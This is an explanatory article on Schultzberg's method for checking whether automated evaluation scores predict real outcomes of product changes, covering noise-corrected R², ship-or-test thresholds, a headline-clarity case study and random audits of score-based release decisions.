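Developers usually validate a test by checking that its scores agree with human judgement. Schultzberg, of Spotify, argues that this is the wrong check for a release decision. In his main example, an automated judge rates whether an AI support agent's replies resolve customers' problems. Even if the judge agrees with human experts about individual replies, the company still needs to know whether a change that raises the agent's score will also solve more customers' problems without a transfer to a human or another request within seven days.

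Medical researchers have a similar problem with biomarkers, because a drug can improve a biomarker that correlates with survival across patients without helping them live longer. Schultzberg borrows the term trial-level surrogacy for how well a treatment's effects on a quick measure predict its effects on the outcome. Surrogacy here is a property of the measure and differs from surrogation, which is a mistake a person makes about a measure.

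Schultzberg separates the two kinds of validity with an extreme case in which every change to a product raises the score by 1 or 2 points and, independently, raises or lowers the outcome by 1 point with equal probability. Scores and outcomes are related among the users affected by any one change, but the size of the score increase does not help predict whether the next change will raise or lower the outcome.

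To find out whether score changes predict outcome changes, a team needs a record of past changes with both a test result and an A/B test of each. The statistic R² gives the share of variation in the true outcome effects that the true score effects can predict. Random noise in the record makes R² look smaller than it is. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true R² is 0.6. Real differences between changes make up 4/5 of the variance in the measured score effects and half of the variance in the measured outcome effects, so the team would see

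0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that took 0.24 at face value might discard a useful test. Schultzberg corrects for noise by subtracting the known amount from the variances before calculating R².

Even with a true R² of 0.6, the team in the illustration could make few decisions from the score alone. With a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the team could ship a change if its score rose by at least 2.94 points and drop it if the score fell by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes would qualify for shipping and 6% for dropping, so the other 80% would still need an A/B test.

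Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy archive, a collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was 0.023, so clarity predicted about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. Under the resulting rule, a change could ship without an A/B test only if it raised the clarity rating by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

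Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise wasn't the problem. But a clear headline doesn't necessarily get more clicks, and one that gives away the point may leave readers with less reason to click. The result shows that a precise score can be almost useless for predicting an outcome it wasn't designed to measure, not that AI evaluations are generally poor predictors.

Mixing different kinds of change can produce the opposite error. In another constructed example, one group of changes does badly on both score and outcome and another does well on both, but score and outcome are unrelated within each group (R² = 0). When the team combines the groups, R² rises to 0.81. Similarly, a benchmark that clearly separates old, weak models from new, strong ones may not help in choosing between two versions of the same model.

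### Why some decisions need a random audit

If a team A/B tests changes with middling scores but ships high-scoring changes without a test, its tests won't show whether high scores still predict good outcomes. High scores could stop predicting them, even while middling scores still do, if developers found ways to raise the score that don't help users.

Schultzberg proposes running an A/B test on a random share of the changes that the team would otherwise ship based on their scores. The selection has to be random because reviewers would tend to pick the changes they already doubted, and the team would then learn little from the results about the changes reviewers trusted. Most users can have the new version while the test runs, so testing needn't delay the release.

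A simulation shows how much the audits could help. In each round, the team considers 150 changes. From the seventh round on, score gains above 2 points bring diminishing benefits and eventually do harm.

| | No random audits | Audits of 40% of would-be releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the team detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Harmful changes shipped per run after the problem began | 59 | 23 |

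Without audits, 31% of the changes shipped based on their scores were harmful, although the team had set a limit of 10%. The team still monitored its ordinary A/B tests, but these contained too few of the affected changes to reveal the problem. With audits, the team detected the problem after a median of 3.5 rounds and then went back to testing every change. These figures depend on how Schultzberg set up the failure, and a smaller or slower failure would be harder to detect.

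Developers are best placed to use this method because they control releases and can measure what happens afterward. Auditors could check that the developer audited a random sample of its release decisions and included the embarrassing results. Raters don't make release decisions, but a company could follow up on a random sample of the answers they preferred, for example by running those that are programs on new inputs.

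### Correct rules, mistaken beliefs and rare harms

Checking scores against outcomes corrects the decision rule but may not change the evaluator's beliefs. A release manager could believe that the score is the same thing as helpfulness and still send a change to an A/B test because the rule requires it. The rule protects the company without having to change anyone's mind, but only where people can't override it or choose which outcome to check.

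The outcome used in an audit is usually another measure. After the GPT-4o update, random audits that used the same outcome as OpenAI's A/B test would have repeated the mistake. A company needs an outcome closer to what it cares about, such as whether users still think the advice was good a week later, though even that would miss harm that users never noticed.

Repeated checks might also change beliefs, especially if each evaluator wrote down a forecast first and later saw how wrong it was. Schultzberg didn't study this. Researchers could test it by giving only half of a company's reviewers the audit results for their own decisions, then asking all of them to judge new files in which the score conflicts with the other evidence.

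Rare harms are much harder to check. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives one catastrophic answer per million conversations and another gives two per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 24 million conversations with each version and would have to recognise every catastrophic answer. A very large company might have enough conversations, but it couldn't responsibly let the harm happen just to count it. If a catastrophe has never happened, there are no outcomes to check against.

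Developers can look at less serious events, such as attempted attacks that another safeguard stopped, or run a more demanding test under controlled conditions. But evaluators can mistake these measures for safety too. A record of successful predictions about ordinary product changes is weak evidence about catastrophic ones, because the two are different classes of change in Schultzberg's sense, and R² may be good for one class and 0 for the other.
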